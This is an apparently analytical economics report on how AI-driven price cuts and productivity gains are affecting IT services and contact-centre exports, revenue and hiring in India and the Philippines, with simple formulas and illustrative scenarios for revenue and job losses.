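Revenue per employee grew by only about 1 per cent over the year at Infosys and HCLTech. AI may still have made their employees more productive, because lower prices can offset the effect of higher output on revenue. If each employee completes 10 per cent more work and the price of that work falls by 9 per cent, revenue per employee stays about the same.

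Hiring has changed more than headcount has. Four of the five companies hired about 40,000 graduates in the half-year: 24,000 at TCS, 8,000 at Infosys, 7,200 at HCLTech and 1,000 at Wipro. Since the combined headcount of all five grew by only 16,055, departures must have exceeded experienced hires by at least 24,000. Some of this gap is normal, because these companies train graduates and then lose many of them to other employers, including GCCs.

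But AI probably explains some of the gap. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says companies are laying off more staff with five to twelve years' experience than they are replacing. The affected jobs are in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support. Sharma says overall IT hiring is down 3 per cent, while specialist roles in fields such as AI and cybersecurity are growing by about 16 per cent a year.

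### The Philippine figures

Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, taking the total to 1.68 million. Their revenue rose by 6.9 per cent to $33.9 billion, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Employment in the whole IT-BPM industry grew by 3.7 per cent.

Revenue per contact-centre worker, the closest thing to a price in these figures, rose by about 3 per cent, from $19,600 to $20,200. A collapse in prices would normally have lowered it, but inflation, AI and a shift to better-paid services could each have helped to raise it.

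Ayeng describes the 60,000 as new hires, but the figure is the net increase in headcount. Contact centres have high turnover, so they have to hire far more people than that. Hiring could have fallen even as headcount grew if fewer people left.

The contact-centre association's forecasts for 2026 are lower, with employment growing by 2.8 per cent in its sector and 2.6 per cent across the whole industry. A September headline in 菲律宾商报, *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026), forecasts industry revenue of $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising output without additional staff.

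### The lower targets for 2028

In July 2026 IBPAP lowered its goals for the industry. In 2022 it had aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the cut to AI, changes in what clients buy, and stronger foreign competition.

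J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in The Straits Times that the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan. The old target of 2.5 million workers in 2028 would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year from 1.9 million in 2025. The new target of 2.14 million requires roughly 4 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent achieved in 2025.

Revenue per worker supports this argument. The original plan implied $23,600 per worker. If the lower revenue figure goes with the lower workforce figure, the new range implies $23,400 to $23,600. IBPAP therefore expects a smaller industry than it did in 2022, but not one that needs fewer workers per dollar of revenue than originally planned.

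Punongbayan's calculation uses the top of the new range. At the bottom, employment would shrink by 0.9 per cent a year while revenue grew by 2.7 per cent. IBPAP expects 1.96 million workers at the end of 2026, so dropping to 1.85 million by 2028 would mean losing 110,000 jobs in about two years, a steeper fall than the annual rate suggests.

### The case that the industry is absorbing AI

Philippine contact centres employed more people and had higher revenue three years after ChatGPT's release, despite predictions since then that call centres would be among the first businesses to shrink. Companies are also still investing there. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Concentrix plans a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs and that Omega Healthcare wants to double its Philippine staff to 5,000. Plans can change, but a company's commitment of money to a new site is better evidence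 of expected demand than a trade association's optimism.

India's experience also fits this reading. Software exports grew faster in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, and the largest companies have won AI work quickly enough to offset their losses elsewhere. HCLTech raised its margin and said it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation".

AI may also stay more expensive than offshore staff for some work. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost today. This is the weakest part of the case because it depends on AI prices several years ahead.

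### The case that totals hide an early decline

Industry totals react slowly because outsourcing contracts run for years. Many outsourcing workers in Manila in 2025 were serving clients who had signed before AI agents could do much of the job. The Philippine results end in 2025, so they don't include any effect of this year's much stronger models.

Philippine outsourcing employment grew by 8.2 per cent in 2023, according to Ammachchi, but at less than half that rate in 2025. The research firm Cavell expects the number of contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. If so, AI would eliminate more than half of the growth otherwise expected, but employment would still reach a record.

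The totals may also include some people without work. Philippine employers can place staff on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Former employees of the American outsourcing firm TTEC have complained to the labour department that they lost their jobs after Verizon ended its contract, and TTEC has allegedly put at least 1,500 people on floating status. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the industry's workforce, and Verizon may have ended the contract for reasons other than AI. But nobody has a reliable count of workers on floating status across the industry.

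Nasscom, the trade body for India's IT industry, has become more cautious about AI. In June, *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026) described AI as an opportunity for the whole industry. By November, Nasscom was warning that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

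The absorption reading better fits the industry totals up to early 2026. But an early decline in the older work at the largest Indian companies now looks more likely than not, because prices are down and non-AI revenue is falling at both TCS and Infosys. The Philippine figures are too old to show whether call centres have reached the same point.

### Other causes of the slowdown

Client spending weakened before AI agents were capable of much. The rating agency Crisil says AI, weak discretionary spending and geopolitical uncertainty are deepening a slowdown that has lasted four years (Prokerala, *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals*, 2026). Nervous clients usually postpone new projects first and keep paying for maintenance, but Nomura finds especially large price cuts in maintenance and infrastructure services, which suggests that AI is adding to the slowdown.

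War and high energy prices make some clients poorer and others richer. TCS's revenue from energy, resources and utilities companies rose by 5.7 per cent, while revenue from consumer businesses fell by 1 per cent. A fall in orders from retailers is therefore weak evidence about AI unless other clients also spend less.

Currency movements can distort prices as well as revenue. A programmer on an unchanged rupee salary cost about 8 per cent less in dollars than a year earlier, so part of the discount that clients received could have come from the exchange rate. A weaker rupee also helps profits at TCS, which pays many of its staff in rupees and earns most of its revenue abroad. TCS's operating margin still fell from 25.2 to 24 per cent over the year. The company says it is prioritising investment, and it has also hired more subcontractors.

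The growth of GCCs also takes revenue from outsourcing firms, although India still exports the work. The reverse may happen too, as Nomura expects some multinationals to sell their GCCs to Indian IT companies over the next 12 to 24 months. The buyers would immediately gain revenue and employees, but India would be exporting the same work as before.

The Philippines also faces American efforts to bring call centres home. Congress is considering a bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, has also proposed onshoring measures. Punongbayan notes that clients may postpone expansion in Manila before any new rule takes effect. The resulting drop in hiring would look much like displacement by AI.

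Restrictions could also speed up automation. In the earlier worked example, AI had to settle 43 per cent of cases to save money in Manila but only 24 per cent in an American call centre. A client that can no longer use Filipino agents may therefore buy AI instead of hiring many Americans.

### Which figures would turn first

Hiring usually changes before headcount does, and by a larger percentage. A call centre with 1,000 agents and 40 per cent annual turnover has to hire 400 people a year to stay the same size. If AI reduces the number of agents it needs by 10 per cent, it can hire 300 and dismiss nobody. Hiring then falls by 25 per cent and headcount by 10 per cent.

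The workers affected first may differ between the two countries. A Stanford study of American payroll data, which Punongbayan cites, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers, largely because of weaker hiring. Hiring of beginners is therefore a sensible indicator for Philippine call centres. Indian IT companies are still hiring graduates, so the number of experienced staff they replace may be a better indicator in India.

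The table runs roughly from the earliest indicators to the latest.

| Indicator | Sign of a turn | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal price for the same work | A second round of large cuts | Savings of 25 to 40% in India | Contracts are private |
| Organic revenue from non-AI work | Falls for several quarters in constant currency | Down 1.3 to 1.6% in a quarter at Infosys and TCS, before removing acquisitions | Companies can relabel work as AI |
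| Entry-level and replacement hiring | Fewer hires while turnover is unchanged | Weak replacement of experienced Indian IT staff | Slow client spending has the same effect |
| Staff on floating status | A rise across many employers | At least 1,500 alleged at TTEC | No industry-wide count |
| Total headcount | A fall over a full year | Up 3.7% in the Philippines in 2025 | Graduate intakes distort quarterly figures |
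| Services exports | A fall in dollars, excluding travel and transport | India's total up about 11% in July to September | GCCs can hide losses at outsourcing firms |
| Annual industry surveys | A fall in revenue or jobs | India's software exports up 8.2% to March 2026 | Results arrive months after the year ends |

The value of new contracts is a moderately useful measure of demand. TCS signed $9.6 billion in new contracts in July to September, slightly more than in the previous quarter. But a client that extends a contract from three years to five can raise its total value while paying less each year.

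Job advertisements in the United States would help separate the effects of AI from those of onshoring. If call centres in Manila hire less while American ones advertise more jobs, clients are probably moving the work home. If hiring falls in both countries while customers make as many requests as before, AI is the more likely cause.

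## Calculating the size and speed of a fall in earnings and jobs

Prices are falling in India and growth is slowing in the Philippines, but neither trend tells an analyst how large the loss could become. Two short formulas, one for export revenue and one for jobs, give a rough answer. They need four inputs:

- *p* is the fall in the price clients pay for the same service, so 0.3 means 30 per cent.
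- *e* is the price elasticity of demand.
- *k* is the exporter's new share of the market divided by its old share.
- *g* is the growth in output per worker, so 0.4 means that each worker completes 40 per cent more.

When the price falls to (1 − *p*) of its old level, clients buy (1 − *p*)^(−*e*) times as much. The exporter's sales change by that factor multiplied by *k*. Multiplying sales by the new price gives revenue, and dividing them by the new output per worker gives jobs:

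revenue factor = (1 − *p*)^(1 − *e*) × *k*

jobs factor = (1 − *p*)^(−*e*) × *k* ÷ (1 + *g*)

The formula uses a power because multiplying the percentage price cut by the elasticity is inaccurate for a cut as large as 30 per cent. An elasticity of one should leave total spending unchanged. Under simple multiplication, clients would buy 30 per cent more at 70 per cent of the original price, so spending would fall by 9 per cent. With the power, they buy 43 per cent more, which keeps spending the same.

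### Illustrations for the Philippines

The Philippine IT-BPM industry earned just over $40 billion in 2025 and employed about 1.9 million people, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). Suppose AI lets each worker complete 40 per cent more, prices fall by 30 per cent and the Philippines keeps nine-tenths of its market share. If demand responds weakly, with an elasticity of 0.5, the formulas give:

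revenue: 0.7^0.5 × 0.9 = 0.753

jobs: 0.7^(−0.5) × 0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.768

Revenue falls by 25 per cent, or $9.9 billion, and the industry loses 23 per cent of its jobs, about 440,000. With an elasticity of 1.5, revenue and jobs both rise because clients buy so much more of the cheaper service. The table also includes a case in which the Philippines keeps only a tenth of its market share, roughly what happened to India's indigo exporters. All the rows are illustrations rather than forecasts.

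| Illustration | *e* | *k* | Revenue | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand response | 0.5 | 0.9 | $30.1 billion (−25%) | 1.46 million (−23%) |
| Strong demand response | 1.5 | 0.9 | $43.0 billion (+8%) | 2.09 million (+10%) |
| Indigo-like loss, weak response | 0.5 | 0.1 | $3.3 billion (−92%) | 0.16 million (−91%) |
| Indigo-like loss, strong response | 1.5 | 0.1 | $4.8 billion (−88%) | 0.23 million (−88%) |

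If 65 to 85 per cent of revenue stays in the country, as estimated earlier, losing $9.9 billion would cost the Philippines income worth 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of its 2024 GDP. The loss in the third row would cost it 5 to 7 per cent. The losses would be larger if firms also sent more of their remaining revenue abroad to rent AI.

Revenue and jobs change by nearly the same percentage in these examples because clients receive nearly all of the saving. A worker who completes 40 per cent more tasks in the same time needs 29 per cent less time for each one, and the price per task falls by about the same percentage.

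Some contracts split the saving between supplier and client. Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026) reports that the American IT company Cognizant and the lorry maker Daimler Truck agreed in February to share the savings from AI. If Philippine firms kept half of the saving, prices would fall by only 14 per cent. In the weak-response case, the higher price would limit the fall in revenue to 17 per cent instead of 25. Jobs, however, would fall by 31 per cent instead of 23, because the higher price would attract fewer extra orders while each worker still completed 40 per cent more work.

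### Which input matters most

The next table starts from an elasticity of 1, the middle of the range, with the other inputs as before. With these inputs, revenue falls by 10 per cent and jobs by 8 per cent. Each row changes only one of the four inputs.

| Input | Range tried | Change in revenue | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share ratio, *k* | 0.1 to 1.2 | −90% to +20% | −90% to +22% |
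| Elasticity, *e* | 0.5 to 1.5 | −25% to +8% | −23% to +10% |
| Output per worker, *g* | 0.15 to 1.0 | −10% throughout | +12% to −36% |
| Price fall, *p* | 0.1 to 0.3 | −10% throughout | −29% to −8% |

Choosing the ranges takes judgement, but market share matters most under any reasonable choice. Revenue and jobs are both proportional to market share, and some exporters have lost nearly all of theirs in the past. Stronger demand cannot make up for a loss that large. If the Philippines kept a tenth of its share and prices fell by 30 per cent, demand would need a price elasticity of about 7.5 for revenue to recover.

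Elasticity has the second-largest effect on revenue, but output per worker affects jobs more than elasticity does. With *k* at 0.9 and the other inputs unchanged, jobs grow only if elasticity exceeds about 1.24, and revenue grows only if it exceeds about 1.3.

### Evidence on prices and output per worker

The evidence is strongest for prices, though nearly all of it comes from Indian IT. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the Indian company Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients want the same work for 25 to 30 per cent less. That fits the savings Nomura reports, so a 30 per cent price fall is realistic for software maintenance. It may be too large for Philippine call centres, where revenue per worker rose in 2025.

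Output per worker is harder to establish. The 15 per cent gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured came from a much older AI model. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, gives a hypothetical example of three engineers doing work that used to take five, a gain of 67 per cent, to show how clients argue for a lower price.

Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, says some competitors are promising productivity gains of 70 to 80 per cent over five to seven years and guaranteeing their prices. A 75 per cent gain could mean that output per worker rises by 75 per cent, so each task needs 43 per cent less labour, or that the labour needed falls by 75 per cent, so output per worker quadruples. Joshi considers such promises irrational in either case, and Infosys has walked away from contracts it thought would be unprofitable.

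Output per worker can also grow much faster than prices fall when AI handles whole cases. In the earlier customer support example, AI settled 60 per cent of cases, the rest took longer than average, and the cost of a completed case fell from $5 to $4. If an outsourcing firm in Manila ran that service and charged $4, its price would fall by 20 per cent and each agent would cover about twice as many cases. With weak demand and *k* at 0.9, revenue would fall by 20 per cent and jobs by 52 per cent.

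The same automation enters the formulas differently if the client runs it. When an American bank uses its own AI to settle those cases, the Philippine firm loses the work, so *k* falls and *g* may not change. An analyst has to avoid counting the same AI system under both *k* and *g*.

### Evidence on demand

Gajbhiye, Kundu and colleagues provide the closest available estimate of elasticity in the Reserve Bank of India's bulletin. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 to measure how India's services exports respond to the real exchange rate, which compares Indian prices with those of its trading partners. When India became 1 per cent more expensive, the volume of its services exports fell by 0.8 to 1.3 per cent.

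This figure mixes *e* with *k*. A weaker rupee makes India cheaper than its rivals, so India wins customers from them as well as selling more to its own, which suggests that *e* alone is below the estimate. AI lowers the rivals' prices too, so it doesn't give India that advantage. But many Indian firms bill in dollars, so a weaker rupee may lower the client's price only partly, which would make the estimate too low. The data also include travel and transport. The study makes an elasticity below one somewhat more likely than an elasticity of 1.5, but the evidence is weak.

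The investment firm CLSA is more optimistic. It thinks the extra work from AI could outweigh the loss from lower prices by the year to March 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, says new work has offset the pressure so far, and that future growth depends on how far new work can stay ahead of that pressure.

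Demand also grows for reasons the formulas leave out. Gajbhiye and colleagues find that a 1 per cent rise in rich countries' GDP raises India's services exports by 2.5 to 2.8 per cent. If those economies grow by 2 per cent a year, India's services exports would grow by at least 5 per cent a year. Part of that growth may reflect cheaper communication and the spread of GCCs, which may not continue at the same rate.

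Suppose Philippine revenue would grow by 5 per cent a year without AI, reaching $51 billion after five years. If AI lowered that total by 25 per cent, the industry would earn $38 billion, slightly less than in 2025. Official figures would show stagnation, although AI would be costing the industry almost $13 billion a year.

### The case that AI will send more work abroad

Richard Baldwin, whose 2020 paper with Forslid recommended exporting services, now argues that AI will increase offshoring. In a talk summarised by IMA India, he says language models give workers in poorer countries skills that were once concentrated among well-paid professionals, and live speech translation lets them serve clients whose language they do not speak.

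Baldwin supports the first point with an experiment in which freelancers from a rich country and an emerging economy did the same tasks with and without ChatGPT. The rich-country workers did better without it, but the gap narrowed considerably when both groups used it, and evaluators found it harder to tell which country the work came from. Wages adjust more slowly than productivity, so clients would have a stronger reason to hire abroad while the pay gap lasted.

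In a January 2025 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Raghuram Rajan made a related case for exporting skilled services. Companies had learned to manage people remotely during the pandemic, and multinationals from JPMorgan to Qualcomm were hiring Indian engineers, lawyers and consultants for their GCCs. Rajan focused on remote work and wage gaps and said little about AI. He also assumed that rich countries were unlikely to restrict services trade, because they export so many services themselves. The American proposals against offshore call centres have since weakened that assumption.

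More offshoring would not necessarily benefit today's exporters. Baldwin warns that India and the Philippines are losing the advantage of good English because translation lets workers in Latin America, China and other parts of Asia compete. Suppose companies now send 20 per cent of their office work abroad, and AI raises this to 26 per cent. If the Philippine share of that offshore work drops from 15 to 12 per cent, *k* is 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04. The Philippine share of all office work rises only from 3 to 3.12 per cent. With the other inputs from the weak-response illustration, revenue still falls by 13 per cent and jobs by 11 per cent.

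### The case that clients will automate at home

AI Frontiers takes the opposite view, arguing that clients will have no wage gap left to exploit if AI can work as a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of the decade and costs less than a person in a developing country. The article cites a prediction that Indian outsourcing will lose perhaps half a million jobs in three years, about a tenth of India's technology services workforce.

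Indian IT executives told Reuters that they are already losing some work entirely because customers use AI to do it themselves. If clients automated 30 per cent of the work in the previous example, *k* would fall from 1.04 to 0.73. Revenue would then fall by 39 per cent and jobs by 38 per cent.

Offshoring would make up for that automation only if companies sent 43 per cent more of the remaining work abroad. That may be difficult, because the work still done at home often depends on knowing the company or its customers. Much of the work already sent abroad could be described in written procedures, which also help companies hand it to an AI agent.

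Baldwin's argument applies to work that still needs a person, since it then makes sense to employ that person in a cheaper country. Accounting advice and engineering design plausibly need one, but data entry and password resets are much less likely to. Both sides could also be right at different times, since AI can make a worker in Nairobi good enough for a job several years before it makes the job unnecessary. In that case, an exporter would gain market share before losing it.

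India's export figures are not yet conclusive. Exports grew faster in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, so clients had not cut India's share by much. Mid-sized Indian firms are taking business from the largest ones. In April to June 2026, Persistent's revenue grew by 16 per cent and Coforge's by a third, while revenue at four of the largest firms grew by only 1 to 3 per cent. Business that moves between Indian firms does not change *k* for the country, so an analyst who looked only at TCS and Infosys would underestimate *k*.

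### How quickly contracts reprice

The formulas give the size of a loss but not how long it takes. Contract renewals provide a first estimate of the speed. If a quarter to a third of contracts renew each year, and AI adds 10 to 15 percentage points to the renewal discount, revenue falls by about 2.5 to 5 per cent a year (0.25 × 10 and 0.33 × 15). This assumes that clients do not respond to lower prices by buying more.

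Analysts' estimates fall inside that range. Nomura expects a drag of 3 to 4 per cent this financial year, and the brokerage Kotak expects 3 to 3.5 per cent a year until March 2028, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

Cognizant's finance chief, Jatin Dalal, gave similar estimates before this year's price cuts. Bardia (2025), in *Clients nudge IT firms to redo contracts as AI spells savings*, reports that clients used to renegotiate 15 to 20 per cent of Cognizant's contracts each year, at discounts of 15 to 20 per cent. That lowered revenue by about 3 per cent a year even without AI, and new business more than made up for it. Dalal expected AI to raise the figures to about 25 per cent of contracts and discounts of 20 to 25 per cent, which would lower revenue by 5 to 6 per cent. By these figures, AI adds two to three percentage points to the annual loss.

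If prices fell by 3.5 per cent a year, they would take ten years to fall by 30 per cent. If every client won a 30 per cent cut at its next renewal, prices would fall that far in three or four years.

Many clients no longer wait for renewal to renegotiate. Some reopen contracts within 24 months of signing, according to HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026). The pressure is greatest on contracts worth more than $50 million a year, so a few clients can affect a large share of revenue. If half of all business were repriced each year, an extra discount of 12.5 percentage points would lower revenue by over 6 per cent a year.

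That would be an extreme case at present. The research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that mid-contract renegotiation over AI is becoming more common but is not yet widespread. It happens mostly at large companies that can measure what AI has saved. Nearshore Americas' *Global Clients Demand that Indian Firms Slash Fees* cites analysts who think clients are reopening 20 to 30 per cent of current contracts, about as many as would normally come up for renewal in a year. Clients are also signing shorter contracts, so the next round of price cuts will probably arrive sooner than this one did.

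### What could speed up or slow down the loss

Contracts delay a client's switch to AI by a few years at most. Madder and indigo lost half their markets within a decade, while jute took nearly thirty years to do so in rich countries. Contracts alone could not give call centres as much time as jute growers had. Losing half a market over ten years means losing 6.7 per cent of the remaining share each year, compared with 2.3 per cent over thirty years.

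Whether exports shrink at that rate depends on how fast the market grows. If demand for office services grew by 5 per cent a year, an exporter losing share as slowly as jute did would still sell nearly 3 per cent more each year, while one losing share over ten years would sell 2 per cent less each year. These figures are again illustrative and leave out any fall in price.

Large clients probably move slowly mainly because AI has to be integrated with their own systems. Once a bank has connected an AI agent, adding another task is much cheaper, so adoption could be slow at first and then fast. An analyst quoted by HFS Research says AI produces productivity gains within quarters, whereas earlier automation took years. According to webindia123, Nomura says large companies are moving from trials to wider use but expects them to keep needing outside firms to fit AI into their operations. That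 would help outsourcing firms keep their clients.

Regulation could reduce the losses or add to them. Rules that require a named person to approve a loan or an insurance decision would slow automation, but the client can often employ that person in its own country. A law against offshore call centres would reduce *k* as soon as it took effect, regardless of how good the AI was.

High staff turnover spares many current employees from dismissal, but it does not slow the loss of jobs. A call centre with 40 per cent annual turnover that stopped hiring would take about six months to shrink by 23 per cent, the fall in the weak-response illustration.

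### Published forecasts for India

Capital Economics, a consultancy, produced one of the best-known forecasts. The Economist's *Will services make the world rich?* (2024) reports the firm's view that AI could cause the "slow demise" of India's services exports and cut the country's annual growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for a decade.

After ten years, India's GDP would be 3 to 4 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. India's digital services exports contribute domestic value added of about 4.4 to 5.7 per cent of GDP, so the forecast is equivalent to losing well over half of the industry's contribution, assuming the industry would otherwise have grown as fast as the economy. Part of the loss could also fall on shops and suppliers that depend on the industry.

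India's government repeated the forecast in its annual Economic Survey but described it differently. According to India Seatrade News' *‘Advent of AI’ may slow down growth of India’s services export*, the government said that growth in services exports, not in the whole economy, could decline by 0.3 to 0.4 points a year. Exports would then be only 3 to 4 per cent smaller after a decade. That effect is too trivial to fit the phrase "slow demise", so The Economist's wording is much more likely to be right.

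A Morgan Stanley forecast allows a rough check of the Capital Economics forecast. KNN India's *AI Poses Challenge To India's Services-Led Growth Model, Manufacturing Push Needed* (2026) reports that the bank expects India's IT services exports to grow by 4.4 per cent a year, down from 9.8 per cent over the previous five years. It puts services exports at $321 billion, or 7.9 per cent of GDP. Slowing their growth by 5.4 points would take about 0.43 points off GDP growth if all the revenue stayed in India. If 65 to 85 per cent stayed, the loss would be 0.28 to 0.36 points, which is very close to the Capital Economics forecast.

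The agreement is partly luck, because the $321 billion figure probably includes services outside IT. Using the Reserve Bank's figure of $221 billion for software services exports lowers the result to about 0.2 to 0.25 points. Either way, the effect would be large enough to matter for a country with a growing workforce, but India's economy would keep expanding.

Morgan Stanley's slowdown also compounds, so a country can suffer a large loss from AI without its exports ever declining. After five and a half years, exports would be 25 per cent smaller than if the old growth rate had continued, the same proportion as in the weak-response illustration. After ten years, they would be about 54 per cent larger than today but 40 per cent smaller than on the old path.

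Axis Bank is less worried. It estimates that software and business services exports contributed 0.8 percentage points of India's GDP growth in the year to March 2026, and finds no evidence of a slowdown. Its technology analysts think AI may increase demand for Indian IT. If Capital Economics is right, AI would remove a little under half of those 0.8 points. The rating agency Moody's warns of job losses in countries that depend on outsourcing but finds no clear effect on India yet, according to Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026).

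Forecasters also disagree about when the effect will peak. Nomura expects Indian IT revenue to grow faster in the year to March 2028, and faster still the year after, as AI work rises from about 10 per cent of the business to 15–20 per cent. Capital Economics expected outsourcing to do well in the near term and suffer later. It also thinks AI could raise India's productivity beyond the next decade by improving health care and education. So far, companies have done worse than some recent forecasts. In February, ICRA's *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026) projected that dollar revenue would grow 3 to 4 per cent in the year to March 2027, but TCS's grew 2.4 per cent in July to September.

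### The Philippine industry's own outlook

BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) describes the Philippine trade association's range for 2028 as running from a downside scenario to a best case. IBPAP (2026) expects future growth to depend less on the number of workers and more on higher-value skills. Revenue per worker rises by 11 to 12 per cent from its 2025 level in both scenarios, but falls by 2 per cent in the weak-response illustration. The association therefore seems to expect firms to keep part of the saving from AI or move into better-paid work, although ordinary inflation could account for much of the increase.

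The downside scenario also assumes healthy demand. It puts employment at 1.85 million in 2028, only 3 per cent lower than in 2025. If each worker completed 40 per cent more work, the industry would have to sell 36 per cent more in three years to keep them all busy. With a 15 per cent gain in output per worker, it would still have to sell 12 per cent more. An analyst testing the country's finances against a serious substitution shock needs a harsher case than the industry's downside scenario.

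## Working out who bears the losses and how long adjustment takes

A fall in export earnings hits outsourcing firms first, but they can pass much of it on. Champaran's indigo planters made their tenants pay part of their losses, and a firm in Manila can hire fewer graduates or give up a floor of its office. Economists call the final distribution of a loss its incidence. An analyst can work it out in three steps:

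1. List everyone who earns money from the exports, and how much.
2. Ask which of them can move to other work or pass the loss to someone else.
3. Follow the effects on people who sell to them, tax them or use the same currency.

The analyst then subtracts any gains that stay inside the country.

### Dividing up the first loss

In the weak-response illustration from the previous section, Philippine outsourcing revenue falls by 25 per cent and jobs by 23 per cent. The table shows how this fall affects pay, other costs and surplus for every 100 pesos of initial revenue, starting from the split in the official survey. The calculation assumes that pay per worker stays the same, and that leases and supply contracts keep other costs fixed for a year, after which firms cut them in proportion to staff numbers.

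| | Before | First year | After leases end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Pay | 44 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Other costs | 42 | 42 | 32.3 |
| Surplus | 14 | −0.5 | 9.2 |

Owners lose their whole surplus at first. Once the leases end, they recover most of it at the expense of landlords and other suppliers. Across the industry, a $9.9 billion fall in revenue would eventually cost workers about $4.1 billion in pay, suppliers $3.9 billion in sales and owners $1.9 billion in profit. These figures are losses before anyone finds other work or customers. An agent who moves to a job at 60 per cent of the old pay loses only 40 per cent of it.

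Many of the owners are foreign, so part of the lost profit would not reduce Philippine incomes. Companies such as TP and Concentrix can also invest in another country, or sell AI services to the same clients. A multinational with its own office in Manila has even less to lose, because it is its own client and keeps the savings from using AI.

In India's IT industry, employees have recently done better than owners. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Jobs* that pay at about 750 firms rose from 37 per cent of revenue in 2020-21 to 49 per cent in 2024-25. The wage bill grew by 85 per cent over those years, but the revenue left after pay grew by only 17 per cent. Competition for staff during the pandemic boom probably explains much of this. The higher pay share gives owners a reason to cut hiring now that prices are falling.

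### Dismissals, missing jobs and lower pay

Workers lose income if an employer dismisses them, never hires them or pays them less. Headcount is a poor measure of the last two losses. Suppose an outsourcing firm with 1,000 staff would have grown to 1,100 next year and raised pay by 6 per cent. Because of AI, it grows only to 1,020 and freezes pay. Headcount rises by 2 per cent and nobody loses a job, but the firm pays 12.5 per cent less in wages than it would have. More than half of that difference would have gone to the 80 people it didn't hire.

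High turnover makes missing jobs harder to see, because many of the people who leave an outsourcing firm move to another one. If 40 per cent of the Philippine industry's 1.9 million workers leave their employer each year, firms have to hire 760,000 people a year to stay the same size. If half of those hires come from other outsourcing firms, the other 380,000 are newcomers. Losing 440,000 jobs over three years, with no dismissals, would then remove 39 per cent of the newcomers' places each year, while headcount would fall by about 8 per cent a year.

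Even dismissals can go unnoticed. Ammachchi reports that Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, because an announcement can attract regulators. In late 2025 Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status, a form of suspension, allegedly for poor performance.

### Early evidence on entry-level hiring

The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) compared online job advertisements, most of them Indian, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Advertised jobs in business services, which include back-office, IT and software work, grew 35 per cent more slowly than other jobs, and their pay fell 8 per cent relative to other jobs. Demand for call-centre agents fell 24 per cent relative to machine operators. Among entry-level jobs, those as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21 per cent more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, while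 senior jobs showed no change.

India's exports of computer services kept growing throughout, so newcomers can lose out even while the trade figures look healthy. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) presents the same results and calls them "job losses" in one place and "hiring losses" in another. "Hiring losses" is the accurate term because the data are counts of job advertisements.

AI is probably not the whole cause. ChatGPT was released as the pandemic hiring boom was ending, and The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to earlier over-hiring as well as automation. Advertisements also fell immediately after the release, before most employers could have made much use of an early chatbot. Jobs such as law and teaching, which are exposed to AI but still depend heavily on people, held up better. This suggests that AI contributed, but those jobs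 had probably not boomed in the pandemic as software jobs had.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. In The Straits Times, Punongbayan cites a June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

Mishra and colleagues surveyed 651 respondents at Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026, with OpenAI's support. Sixty-five per cent said their firm had hired less since introducing AI, and 24 per cent said more. Over the previous two years, 55 per cent reported a fall in entry-level staff at their firm and 35 per cent a rise. More reported a rise than a fall in mid-level staff, and 82 per cent reported no change in senior staff. The survey records the direction of change but not its size, so a cut of five jobs counts the same as a cut of 5,000.

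The survey also found rising demand for software developers, whereas the World Bank found that job advertisements for them had fallen. Both results could be right if firms want fewer beginners and more developers with experience.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. In *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026), IANS cites data from the job site foundit showing that demand for tech work rose while entry-level IT hiring fell. IANS says one in four entry-level IT jobs disappeared in a year, but that figure seems to come from the IT industry's share of all entry-level hiring, which fell from 32 to 24 per cent. IANS also reports that total entry-level hiring fell by 10 per cent, so IT companies probably hired about a third fewer beginners (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675).

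Some of that work has moved to banks, manufacturers, health care companies and GCCs. But across the market, hiring grew only for people with seven to ten years' experience. An engineer who loses a maintenance job at an outsourcing firm may therefore find another job more easily than a graduate finds a first one.

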